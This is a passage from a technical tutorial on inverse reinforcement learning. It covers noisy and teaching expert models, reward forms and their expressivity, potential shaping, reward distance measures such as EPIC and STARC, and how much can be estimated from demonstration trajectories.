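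In the second choice, both options are worth 2 on average, so the soft-optimal expert is indifferent. The trajectory model with transition probabilities gives the certain option a weight of e² ≈ 7.4 and the coin toss a weight of ½e⁴ + ½ ≈ 27.8, almost all of it from winning. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) attributes this risk-seeking to conditioning the transitions, as well as the actions, on success. In the resulting distribution, an expert who tosses the fair coin wins 98 per cent of the time.

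Leaving out the transition probabilities creates a different bias, as the third choice shows. The coin toss doesn't affect the reward, but it creates a second possible trajectory, and each possible trajectory has the same weight. The *Primer* describes the same problem in terms of entropy. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the transitions, so an expert who maximised it would seek out random transitions for their own sake. The *Primer* therefore recommends causal entropy, which counts only the actions, whenever transitions are random.

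*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* removes the risk-seeking by holding the transitions at their true probabilities and fitting only the policy, which brings back the soft Bellman equation. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) objects that the need for this correction suggests the original likelihood was not the right objective. It also points out that the original objective is correct for an agent with a risk-seeking utility function. The learner's choice of model is therefore an assumption about whether the expert is risk-seeking.

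The trajectory model normalises over whole trajectories, so later rewards influence earlier actions. A myopic expert, by contrast, chooses actions in proportion to exp R(s,a) and ignores what follows. In the three-step example, a myopic expert in A would press each button half the time, because the press has no effect on the current reward, but the trajectory model gives "right" a probability of 0.731 on the first press. Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic expert, a conclusion they reach by comparing the trajectory model with the soft-optimal policy one step at a time. This remark misdescribes the trajectory model when transitions are deterministic. In their own appendix, they say that the model is consistent with a soft-optimal agent in that case and differs when transitions are random.

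The appendix also supports a narrower version of the remark, which applies when the expert is soft-optimal, transitions are random, and the learner fits the trajectory model with transition probabilities. In that case, a reward of λ log π_E(a|s) reproduces the expert's trajectories exactly, and a myopic agent with that reward would behave the same way. For an expert who presses "right" with probability 0.711, this reward is −0.34 for "right" and −1.24 for "left" at λ = 1. It already includes the long-run consequences of each press, so it may differ from the expert's true reward and may not carry over to other transitions.

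### An expert who sees more than the learner

Economists explain random-looking choices differently. In Rust's 1987 study of bus engines, which extended McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices to sequences, the decision maker is exactly optimal. At every step, each action a brings an extra payoff ε(a), called a shock, that the expert sees before choosing and the learner never sees. The expert takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a).

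How often the learner sees each action depends on the distribution of the shocks. Rust assumed independent draws from the type 1 extreme value, or Gumbel, distribution. Apart from a constant that sets the mean to zero and cancels out of every comparison, a shock is below x with probability exp(−e^{−x/λ}), where λ is now the scale of the shocks. The expert chooses a when every other shock ε(a′) is below ε(a) + Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′). Fix ε(a) = x, multiply the probabilities of these events, and multiply by the density of x. Collecting the exponents gives

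P(a|s) = ∫ (1/λ) e^{−x/λ} exp(−S e^{−x/λ}) dx, where S = Σ_{a′} exp((Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a))/λ).

Substituting u = e^{−x/λ} turns this into the integral of e^{−Su} from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(Q(s,a)/λ) gives the softmax formula.

We still need to show that Q is the soft value rather than the ordinary one. The highest total Q(s,a) + ε(a) is below x only if every total is, so we multiply the probabilities that each is below x, which gives another Gumbel distribution with the same scale. Its mean is λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ), the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation. An expert who expects new shocks at every future step therefore has the same values as a soft-optimal expert. As Rawat and Rust put it, the entropy term equals the expected value of the payoffs the learner does not see.

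Under this interpretation, the entropy bonus of 6.01 in the running example at λ = 1 is reward the expert actually receives by pressing "left" when the shocks make it the better choice. A machine that took over the buttons and always pressed "right" without seeing the shocks would score 9.5. That is better than the expert's reward of 6.90 if the "left" presses were mistakes, but worse than the expert's total of 12.91 if they were responses to the shocks. The presses are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from the demonstrations whether the machine helps.

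Rawat and Rust call the extreme-value assumption restrictive and say it is popular because it saves computation. Normally distributed shocks, for example, have no such closed formula. The shocks must also be independent from one step to the next, which excludes a lasting preference that the learner does not record. Independence across actions explains the behaviour with the third button in B. Each copy of "right" gets its own shock, so a second copy gives the expert another chance of a high payoff. If the two buttons are really the same action, they should share one shock, which would remove the extra value.

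### An expert with an audience

In all the models so far, the expert acts as if no one were learning from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the demonstration-by-expert assumption and count the noisy expert models of Ramachandran and Amir and of Ziebart and colleagues as variations on it. Their alternative, cooperative IRL, is a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it by watching the human. Because the human also benefits from what the robot does later, an action can be worth taking for the information it gives the robot.

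In the worked example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human acts first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Acting alone, the human would make two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. One of each is always worth 1, which equals the best alternative only at θ = 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The average of that range is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

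Now let θ be 0.49. Making two staples earns the human a reward of 1.02, and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9, for a total of 46.92. Making one of each earns the human 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each and adds 50, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.02 on its own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), making two paperclips to 92θ, and making one of each to 51. The human should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. The robot's best responses stay the same once it understands this, so neither side has a reason to change. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching adds only about 0.27 to a total of 69, because it matters only when the human is nearly indifferent between staples and paperclips.

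The same action now supports different conclusions about the reward. One of each means that θ is exactly 0.5 if the human is simply performing the task, but θ could be anywhere in the wider range if the human is teaching. The definition of an expert still applies, but to predict what a teacher with a given reward will do, the learner's behaviour model must also include how the teacher expects the learner to interpret the action.

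Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid world, where the robot inferred rewards with Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method. A demonstrator who only performed the task went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator who chose an informative path visited both high-reward areas. Over 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot inferred the reward more accurately and learned a better policy from the informative demonstrations.

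The result also depended on how close to optimal the robot expected the demonstrator to be, and teaching worked best at an intermediate level. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many rewards that share the same best path.

An algorithm produced both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment measures the benefit of teaching, not whether people teach this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that experienced users will. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives a reason to doubt this for complicated robot tasks. Teaching optimally requires thinking about how the robot learns as well as about the task, so a person may find it easier to simply do the task well.

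## The expert's reward: its form, its meaning and when two rewards count as the same

The expert reward R_E is the unknown function that the expert is assumed to pursue. A behaviour model takes a reward function as input, so the setup must specify which functions are candidates for R_E and when two candidates count as the same. Both choices restrict the possible answers before any data are collected.

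### What a reward can depend on

Arora and Doshi give three forms of reward. R(s) depends only on the state, R(s,a) also on the action, and R(s,a,s′) also on the state that the action leads to. In the running example, these take two, four and eight numbers to specify, although only four of the eight describe transitions that can happen. R(s,a,s′) suits rewards that depend on how the state changes. For example, their hand-made reward for a car merging into traffic is +1 when the car's speed relative to its neighbour falls and −1 when it rises, so it requires the relative speed before and after the action.

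For planning in a known M\R, the reward does not need its third argument, s′, because only the average Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) R(s,a,s′) enters the Bellman equation. This average is a reward of the form R(s,a), but it depends on the transitions, so "1 for landing in B" and "1 for pressing right" are interchangeable only as long as pressing right leads to B.

Dropping the action from the reward excludes much more. Each button leads to the same place from A as from B, so under a state-only reward "right" beats "left" by the same amount in both states, 0.9 times the difference in reward between B and A. Such a reward can explain an expert who always presses the same button, but it can explain one who always presses "right" in A and "left" in B only by making that expert indifferent between the buttons. A reward of 1 for exactly those two presses explains the behaviour without indifference, but it has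 to take the form R(s,a).

### Tables, features, networks and programs

A table gives every state, or every state-action pair, its own free number. It excludes nothing that its arguments can express. The price is that the entries have no connection with one another, so what the learner finds out about one state's reward does not carry over to similar states. A table is also impossible when the states are continuous, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses weighted features there instead:

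R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_kφ_k(s,a)

Each feature φ_i is a known function, such as a car's speed, and the learner infers only the weights. Arora and Doshi describe a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres this way, from an expert operator's preferences over 24 features. A policy's feature expectation for φ_i is the expected discounted total of that feature under the policy, μ_i(π) = Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) φ_i(s,a), and the policy's score is the weighted sum Σ_i w_i μ_i(π). With the features "is in B" and "presses right", the policy "always right" has feature expectations of 9.5 and 10, while pressing at random has 5 and 5.

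Choosing a set of features excludes every reward that is not a weighted sum of them. If "presses right" were the only feature, no weight could express a reward for being in B, though any positive weight would predict the correct behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* suggests replacing a car's position at every moment with its average speed. This makes the problem smaller, but no weight on average speed can express a preference for slowing down near a school.

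A neural network computes the reward from the raw state and in effect learns its own features. A large enough network can approximate any continuous reward, so it rules out almost no rewards. But its architecture and training still favour some of the rewards that fit the demonstrations over others, and it is hard to predict which.

A reward can also be a computer program. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) had a language model read expert and random trajectories and write reward functions in Python. A search kept the programs that best separated the expert's states from the others, and the language model revised them using the states they misclassified. The candidate rewards are the programs the language model is likely to write. This set is difficult to describe, but each program is easy to inspect once it is written.

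They compared the programs with two neural-network methods, GAIL and AIRL, on simulated robots. On a four-legged robot, policies trained on the programs scored 5,707 or 6,085, depending on the language model, against 5,521 for GAIL and 4,308 for AIRL. The gap to GAIL is within the variation between runs. On a humanoid robot, the programs scored about 5,900 at best and the networks about 6,500. So using readable rewards loses little or no performance on these tasks. The scores show that the rewards are good for training policies, but not that any of them is the expert's reward.

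### A cause of behaviour or a summary of it

Whether that matters depends on what R_E is supposed to be. One aim of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is to find the reward "being optimized by a natural system", which treats R_E as a cause. On this reading, something in the expert corresponds to the reward, and changing it would change the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng more cautiously write that they "think of the expert as" maximising a reward. R_E is then a summary of the behaviour, and any reward from which the behaviour model predicts that behaviour is adequate.

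Skalse (2025) writes in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the application determines how closely the inferred preferences must match the demonstrator's intentions. They must match as faithfully as possible if the goal is to understand what someone wants, but they need not match if the goal is imitation, as long as they help with imitating the demonstrator.

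The causal reading makes predictions that the summary reading does not. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a standard experiment in which researchers move the water in a rat's maze. A rat that soon stops going to the old place was pursuing water, while a rat that keeps going there was following a habit. Both rats ran the same route before the water was moved, so a reward for reaching water summarises their earlier behaviour equally well, but it was a cause of behaviour only in the first rat.

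Abel and Ho add that even when the expert really has a reward, its individual numbers, such as a reward of 7, mean nothing by themselves. In their account, rewards are notation for an order of preference over policies. If they are right, a learner meant to recover the expert's true reward should look for that order, and different numbers that produce it are equally correct.

### Is a reward shorter than a policy?

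The usual argument for inferring a reward comes from Ng and Russell, who call the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient. Sapora and colleagues repeat the point about succinctness when they argue for writing rewards as code.

The claim is false in the running example, where the policy "always right" is as short as the reward "1 for being in B". Written as a table, a reward is usually longer than a deterministic policy, because the policy lists one action per state while R(s,a) needs a number for every action in every state. The claim is more plausible for a maze with 10,000 cells, four possible moves and one goal. A table of the policy takes two bits per cell, or 20,000 bits, whereas specifying the goal cell takes 14 bits.

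But that policy can be written more briefly than in a table. "Take the shortest route to this cell" needs only the 14 bits, plus a planning program whose length does not depend on the goal. If a reward has a single best policy, anyone with M\R and a planner can reconstruct that policy from the reward. Conversely, a reward of 1 for doing what policy π does, and 0 for anything else, makes π the only optimal policy, so every deterministic policy has some reward that is hardly longer to describe than the policy itself. Given M\R, the shortest description of a deterministic policy therefore differs in length by at most a fixed amount from that of the simplest reward that makes it the only optimal policy.

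The claim can still hold in practice. Planning takes time, so a policy that must act quickly can't recompute its route at every step, and in usable form it may be much longer than the reward. Sapora and colleagues also cite Cook's 1971 work on computational complexity, which fits this version of the claim better because it concerns the time needed to solve problems, not the length of their descriptions. Learners also search among functions of a simple form, such as a weighted sum of a few features, and a good reward may have that form when no good policy does.

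A reward with 24 weights is short only because somebody has already defined the 24 features. The Gradient points out that writing a reward for driving by hand would require an exhaustive list of relevant behaviours and a weight for each.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

So far we have assumed that some reward fits the expert's aims. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis generalises this assumption, holding that all goals and purposes amount to maximising an expected sum of scalar rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tested the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which may depend on the present state, action and next state but not on earlier history.

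"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all get the highest score from the starting state and every other deterministic policy gets less. The paper proves that, for each kind of task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

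Suppose the expert in the running example only wants to be consistent, so that "always left" and "always right" are acceptable and the two mixed policies are not. If both acceptable policies are optimal, "left" and "right" must tie in both A and B, so the mixed policies are optimal too. Abel and colleagues give a similar example in a grid, where the task is to always move in the same direction.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Skalse and Abate state that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if each state has its own non-empty list of permitted actions and the set contains every policy that stays within those lists. So if a task links the choice in one state to the choice in another, no reward makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. Nor can a reward make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only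 optimal policy, because always playing rock would then be optimal too. This last limit applies only to ordinary optimality. For a soft-optimal expert with a reward of zero everywhere, playing the three equally often is the only optimal policy.

These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that some were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried. Expressible sets became rarer as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They checked each set with a linear programme, which works because a policy's score is linear in the reward. More sets were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to beat all the others and didn't also have to tie with one another. In the running example, for instance, if only "always left" is unacceptable,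 a small reward for each press of "right" is enough.

Despite the theorem, IRL can still find a reward that explains a deterministic expert policy, because its input is a single policy and every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. But that reward may misstate the expert's aim. An expert who presses "right" everywhere for the sake of consistency looks like one who prefers B. The inferred reward then ranks "always left" as the worst policy available, even though this expert would have accepted it.

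Adding memory to the state partly solves the problem of aims that depend on the past. Suppose the expert receives a reward of 1 for its first visit to B and nothing for later visits. No reward defined only on A and B can express this, but an ordinary Markov reward can if the state also records whether the expert has visited B. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the reward machine, a systematic version of this approach that keeps just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov. In its mining example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the market if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. A learner has to choose what to remember before it can infer such a reward.

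In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling and colleagues later studied which preferences a reward can represent. They let policies depend on the whole history of observations and let the discount vary from step to step. According to Abel and Ho's summary, a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. The fifth axiom in effect requires that adding the same step before two outcomes shrinks the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

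Bowling and colleagues also define a preference between policies by the outcomes the policies produce. This definition removes one of the 2021 counterexamples, in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. But people's preferences may still violate the axioms. Completeness, one of the original four, requires that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must rule out goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. A person torn between a career and a family may have such goals, but IRL will still infer a reward that puts them on a common scale.

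Abel and colleagues also prove that some tasks can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, but not by any single reward that works in all of them. This result bears on Ng and Russell's description of the reward as "transferable".

### When two rewards are equivalent

Many of the rewards that fit are equivalent because they rank policies in the same order. Multiplying a reward by a positive number preserves this order because it multiplies every policy's score by that number. Adding a constant k to the reward on every step also preserves it, because it adds k/(1 − γ) to every score.

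Adding a constant to the reward at every step is sure to leave the optimal policy unchanged only if the task never ends or always lasts equally long. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per step and earns 100 on reaching a goal, without discounting. Adding 2 to every step before the goal would turn the loss into a gain of 1, so the optimal policy would be never to reach the goal.

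Klassen's slides explain a 1999 paper with the same title by Ng, Harada and Russell, who were looking for safe ways to give a learning agent hints. With the obvious hint, an extra 3 for every step in the right direction, one step forward and one step back earn the bicycle 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so going round in circles beats reaching the goal. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding towards its goal and ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

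The remedy is to charge for steps back as much as one pays for steps forward. Give each state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any number, and change the reward to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. To prove it, take the Bellman optimality equation for the original reward, subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the sum:

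Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s) = Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_{a′} ( Q\*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The first three terms in the square brackets are R′, so Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for R′. That equation has only one solution, so Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s) is the optimal action value under R′. Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, each state has the same best actions under both rewards.

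Shaping also lowers the value of any fixed policy at each state s by Φ(s). A policy's score is its value averaged over the starting states, so every policy's score changes by the same amount. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which ones are best.

In the running example, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. Pressing "right" in A earned 0 and now earns 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. Pressing "right" in B earned 1 and now earns 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9. Pressing "left" now earns 0 in A and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 in B. The reward "1 for being in B" has become "0.9 for pressing right". The best policy's values in A and B change from 9 and 10 to 9 and 9. Every policy's score falls by 0.5, from 9.5 to 9 for "always right" and from 5 to 4.5 for pressing at random.

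An expert who likes being in B and an expert who likes pressing "right" thus agree about every policy in this M\R. Restricting a learner to state-only rewards rules out the second expert's reward, 0.9 for pressing "right", without any evidence against it.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also shows that shaping and positive scaling are the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when nothing is known about the transitions. With any other change, a policy that is optimal for the new reward is suboptimal for the original in some MDP. When M\R is known, more changes preserve the optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all of them.

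Whether two rewards count as the same also depends on the behaviour model, because rewards that are equivalent for an optimal expert can be different for a noisy one. Shaping the reward or adding a constant to it leaves a soft-optimal expert's policy unchanged, because it shifts the soft values of all actions in a state equally. Scaling the reward does change the policy, because a noisy expert makes fewer mistakes when the reward is larger relative to λ.

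### How far apart two rewards are

An estimate will rarely be equivalent to R_E, so the learner's designer needs a measure of closeness. The simplest is the distance between the numbers, ‖R_E − R̂_E‖, but Arora and Doshi reject it because equivalent rewards can have very different numbers. Write (x, y) for a reward of x in A and y in B. If the true reward is (0, 1), the estimate (−1, 1) is off by 1 in state A, but it equals twice the true reward minus 1, so its best policy is still "always right". If the true reward is (0, 0.01), the estimate (0.01, 0) is off by only 0.01 in each state, but its best policy is "always left", which is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

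Comparing policies directly is better but still crude. A policy that differs from the expert's only by pressing "left" in A is right in half the states, yet with a true reward of (0, 1) an agent that starts in A collects 0 instead of 9. Arora and Doshi therefore recommend inverse learning error (ILE). Plan with the estimated reward to get a policy π̂, then compare it with the expert's policy using the true reward:

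ILE = ‖V^{π_E} − V^{π̂}‖

ILE is zero for the first estimate. For the second, the expert's policy is worth 0.09 in A and 0.10 in B, while "always left" is worth 0 and 0.01, so the error is 0.09 in each state. This is at least 90 per cent of what the expert gets, and it looks small only because the rewards are small. ILE is therefore best read as a share of the available reward. Computing it requires the true reward, so it can be used only in experiments where the researchers chose the reward. It also tests only the one policy that the planner happens to return.

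EPIC and STARC compare the rewards themselves, after removing the differences that don't matter. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC in 2020. Let m(s) be the average reward for a step from s when the action and the next state are drawn at random, and let m̄ be the average of m over random states. EPIC replaces each reward by

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄,

which is potential shaping with Φ = m, followed by subtracting a constant. Any two rewards that differ by shaping end up with the same C. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two versions of C over some chosen distribution of transitions. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so equivalent rewards are at distance 0 and opposite ones at distance 1.

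EPIC uses random next states, so it ignores where actions lead. STARC, a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the transitions into account. One member fixes a policy π, computes Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) for each reward, scales each resulting vector to length 1, and takes the distance between the two. This distance runs from 0 to 2. The table uses the random policy for π and, for EPIC, gives equal weight to the four possible transitions.

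| True reward | Estimate | Largest difference in reward | ILE, worst state | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.01) | (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.9 for pressing "right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1), but −5 for "left" in A | 5 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The EPIC distance is half the STARC distance in every row because random presses make both next states equally likely, as EPIC assumes. This ratio can fail when EPIC's distribution includes impossible transitions, such as pressing "right" and landing in A. If all eight combinations of state, action and next state count equally, the third row's EPIC distance rises from 0 to 0.71, while its STARC distance stays at 0 because the two rewards are indistinguishable under every policy in this M\R. A small STARC distance also limits how much reward an agent can lose by optimising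 the estimate, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. However, computing STARC requires the transitions to be known or sampled.

In the last row, the estimate has the right best policy but exaggerates how bad it is to press "left" in A. ILE doesn't detect this, but EPIC and STARC do, because the exaggeration changes how the other policies compare. For example, pressing "left" only in A and pressing "left" only in B both score 5 on average under the true reward, but under the estimate the first scores −20 and the second still scores 5. The difference doesn't matter to a designer who only wants to imitate the expert, but it does matter for working out which other policies the expert would settle for.

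## Trajectories and demonstration sets

A learner rarely has access to the expert's policy. It usually has only a demonstration set D of N recorded trajectories, from which it must estimate the quantities its method needs. Each trajectory τ lists the state and action at each of H steps. From here on, D contains two three-step trajectories from the running example. The expert starts once in A and once in B and presses "right" at every step, so the state sequences are A-B-B and B-B-B.

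### Which part of a trajectory is evidence

The probability that an expert with policy π_E produces a given trajectory is a product of three kinds of term:

P(τ) = μ(s₀) × Π_t π_E(a_t|s_t) × Π_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

In order, these are the initial term, the policy terms and the transition terms. A different reward would change the policy terms but not μ or T, so only the expert's choices carry information about the reward. When a learner compares two candidate rewards, the other terms cancel. What remains of the log-probability of D is

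log P(D|R) = constant + Σ_{s,a} n(s,a) log π_R(a|s),

where n(s,a) is the number of times D shows action a in state s, and π_R is the policy that the behaviour model predicts for R.

Suppose the expert is soft-optimal with λ = 1. If its reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, it presses "right" with probability 0.711, and A-B-B with three "right" presses has probability 0.5 × 0.711³ = 0.180. If its reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, the same trajectory has probability 0.5 × 0.289³ = 0.012. One trajectory is about 15 times as likely under the first reward as under the second, and the two together are about 221 times as likely. The starting-state probability of 0.5 cancels in these ratios.

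The transitions still matter indirectly, because the learner needs T to work out π_R. The cancellation fails if someone selects the recordings by their outcome. Suppose an expert gambles half the time and wins half its gambles, and someone deletes the recordings of losses. Gambles make up only a third of the remaining recordings, so a learner that doesn't know about the deletions will underestimate how often the expert gambles.

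### The usual assumptions

Most work on IRL assumes that the trajectories are independent, that one expert with one reward produced them all, and that they show every state and action correctly. Different results need different subsets of these assumptions.

Results that count trajectories, such as the error bound below, rely on the trajectories being independent. Ten recorded laps violate this assumption if the driver gets tired over the course of them. Cao and colleagues avoid the assumption by using a single long trajectory. They show that the observed frequencies converge to the true action and transition probabilities if every state-action pair keeps recurring. A soft-optimal expert in the running example meets this condition because it keeps pressing both buttons. An expert that always presses "right" doesn't, since it leaves A after one step and never returns.

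Any method that fits one policy π_R to all of D needs demonstrations from a single expert with a single reward. Feature averages still converge with several experts, but to the average over those experts. Full observation matters most for estimating the policy, which requires matching each action to the right state.

### What the learner estimates

Three estimates cover most of what IRL methods take from D. The first two are frequencies, which estimate the expert's policy and the transitions:

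π̂_E(a|s) = n(s,a) / n(s)

T̂(s′|s,a) = n(s,a,s′) / n(s,a)

Here n(s) counts visits to s, and n(s,a,s′) counts the times that action a in state s led to s′. For T̂, the learner leaves out the last step of each trajectory, since the recording doesn't show where it led. The third estimate is the empirical feature expectation, the average over trajectories of each feature's discounted total:

μ̂_i = (1/N) Σ_j Σ_t γ^t φ_i(s_t,a_t), where j runs over the N trajectories.

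D contains one press in A and five in B, all "right", so the estimated probability of "right" is 1 in both states. It also contains four complete transitions, one from A to B and three from B to B, so T̂ is correct for "right", but D has no data for "left".

How much the learner can trust these frequencies depends on the behaviour model. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi et al., 2021) assumes a deterministic expert, so a single observation in a state reveals the policy there. If the expert is soft-optimal, the learner needs many more observations. Such an expert would press "right" six times in a row with probability 0.13, so D doesn't rule it out. An estimated probability of 1 would also make the log-odds of "right" infinite, which no finite reward can produce. With 71 "right" presses out of 100, the estimated log-odds are 0.895. Dividing by γ gives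 an estimated reward in B that is 0.99 higher than in A, with a standard error of about 0.25.

### How many trajectories are enough

For feature expectations, Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that requires no behaviour model. It limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to be from its expected value, using only their range. If X̄ is the average of N independent quantities between 0 and c, each with expected value E[X], then

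Pr(|X̄ − E[X]| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²/c²).

Take a feature whose value is always between 0 and 1. Its discounted total along a trajectory is at most 1/(1 − γ), so that is the value of c. With k features, the chance that at least one average is off by ε or more is at most k times the bound for one feature. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough that 2k exp(−2Nε²(1 − γ)²) ≤ δ, or

N ≥ log(2k/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²).

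The bound counts trajectories instead of steps because the steps within a trajectory depend on one another. In the running example, with the single feature "in B", getting the error below 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence takes 738 trajectories. With 24 features, as in the helicopter work, the same accuracy takes 1,374. Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories.

Abbeel and Ng give a larger number of demonstrations, 2k log(2k/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)²), for their learner to score within ε of the expert. The additional factor of k comes from measuring the error as the straight-line distance between two lists of k numbers, which can be √k times the largest single error. Syed and Schapire avoid this factor in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* because their reward weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so an error of ε in every feature changes a policy's score by at most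 ε. After corresponding with Abbeel, they suggest that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm doesn't need the factor either.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the totals, so it overestimates how many trajectories the learner needs for most experts. If an expert always presses "right", its total over an endless trajectory is 9 from A and 10 from B, so even one trajectory gives an estimate within 0.5 of the true average of 9.5. If an expert stays where it starts, its total is either 0 or 10, and the learner needs about 380 trajectories for the same accuracy.

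### Recordings that stop early

All of these figures assume that trajectories go on forever. The two in D last three steps, and their discounted counts for "in B" are

A-B-B: 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71

B-B-B: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

The mean is 2.21, while the feature expectation of "always right" over an infinite run is 9.5. The difference of 7.29 is the value of being in B from the fourth step onwards, 0.9³ × 10. None of it is sampling error, because D has one trajectory from each of two equally likely starting states, so more three-step recordings would not reduce it.

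A learner that overlooks this can badly misjudge the expert. Over an infinite run, "always left" has a feature expectation of 0.5 and pressing at random has 5. The estimate of 2.21 for the expert lies between them, so the expert would seem to spend most of its time in A. The learner can avoid this mistake by scoring candidate policies over three steps as well. "Always left" then has 0.5, pressing at random has 1.355, and "always right" has 2.21, which matches the expert exactly.

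The other remedy is to record for longer. Stopping after H steps loses at most γ^H/(1 − γ), so Abbeel and Ng cut trajectories off at H = log_γ(ε(1 − γ)), which keeps the loss within ε. For ε = 0.1 in the example, this takes 44 steps. Action frequencies still converge to the right values when every recording is short, because the expert follows the same policy at every step.

### Missing actions and unreliable states

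Many recordings include the states the expert visited but not the actions it took. Abbeel and Ng define a trajectory as a sequence of states, as do Syed and Schapire. That is enough for them because their features depend only on the state.

A method that needs the policy has to infer the actions from their effects. In the running example this is easy, since a move to B means "right" and a move to A means "left", although the last press of each recording is lost. If the buttons are unreliable, so that "right" leads to B 80 per cent of the time and "left" leads there 20 per cent of the time, an expert that presses "right" with probability p moves to B with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. A learner that observes moves to B 62.7 per cent of the time can solve for p ≈ 0.71, but the error in p is 1/0.6 times any error in the observed frequency. An error in T now also distorts the estimated policy, since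 the policy and transition terms no longer separate. If both buttons had the same effect, the learner could not infer p from the states at all.

Errors in the recorded states cause a bias that more data can't remove. Suppose a sensor reports the wrong state 10 per cent of the time. For "always right", the apparent feature expectation of "in B" is then 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 8.6. If the learner knows the error rate, it can solve this equation for the true value, 9.5.

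Arora and Doshi require perfect observation in their definition and treat incomplete perception as an extension. Incomplete perception makes the problem harder because the learner needs the reward to work out what it didn't see. If a soft-optimal expert goes from A to an unseen state and then to B, the unseen state was B with probability p and A with probability 1 − p, where p depends on the reward the learner is trying to infer. Expectation-maximisation (EM) handles this circularity by alternating between using the current reward to estimate how likely each hidden state is and using those probabilities to improve the reward.

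### Several experts or changing goals

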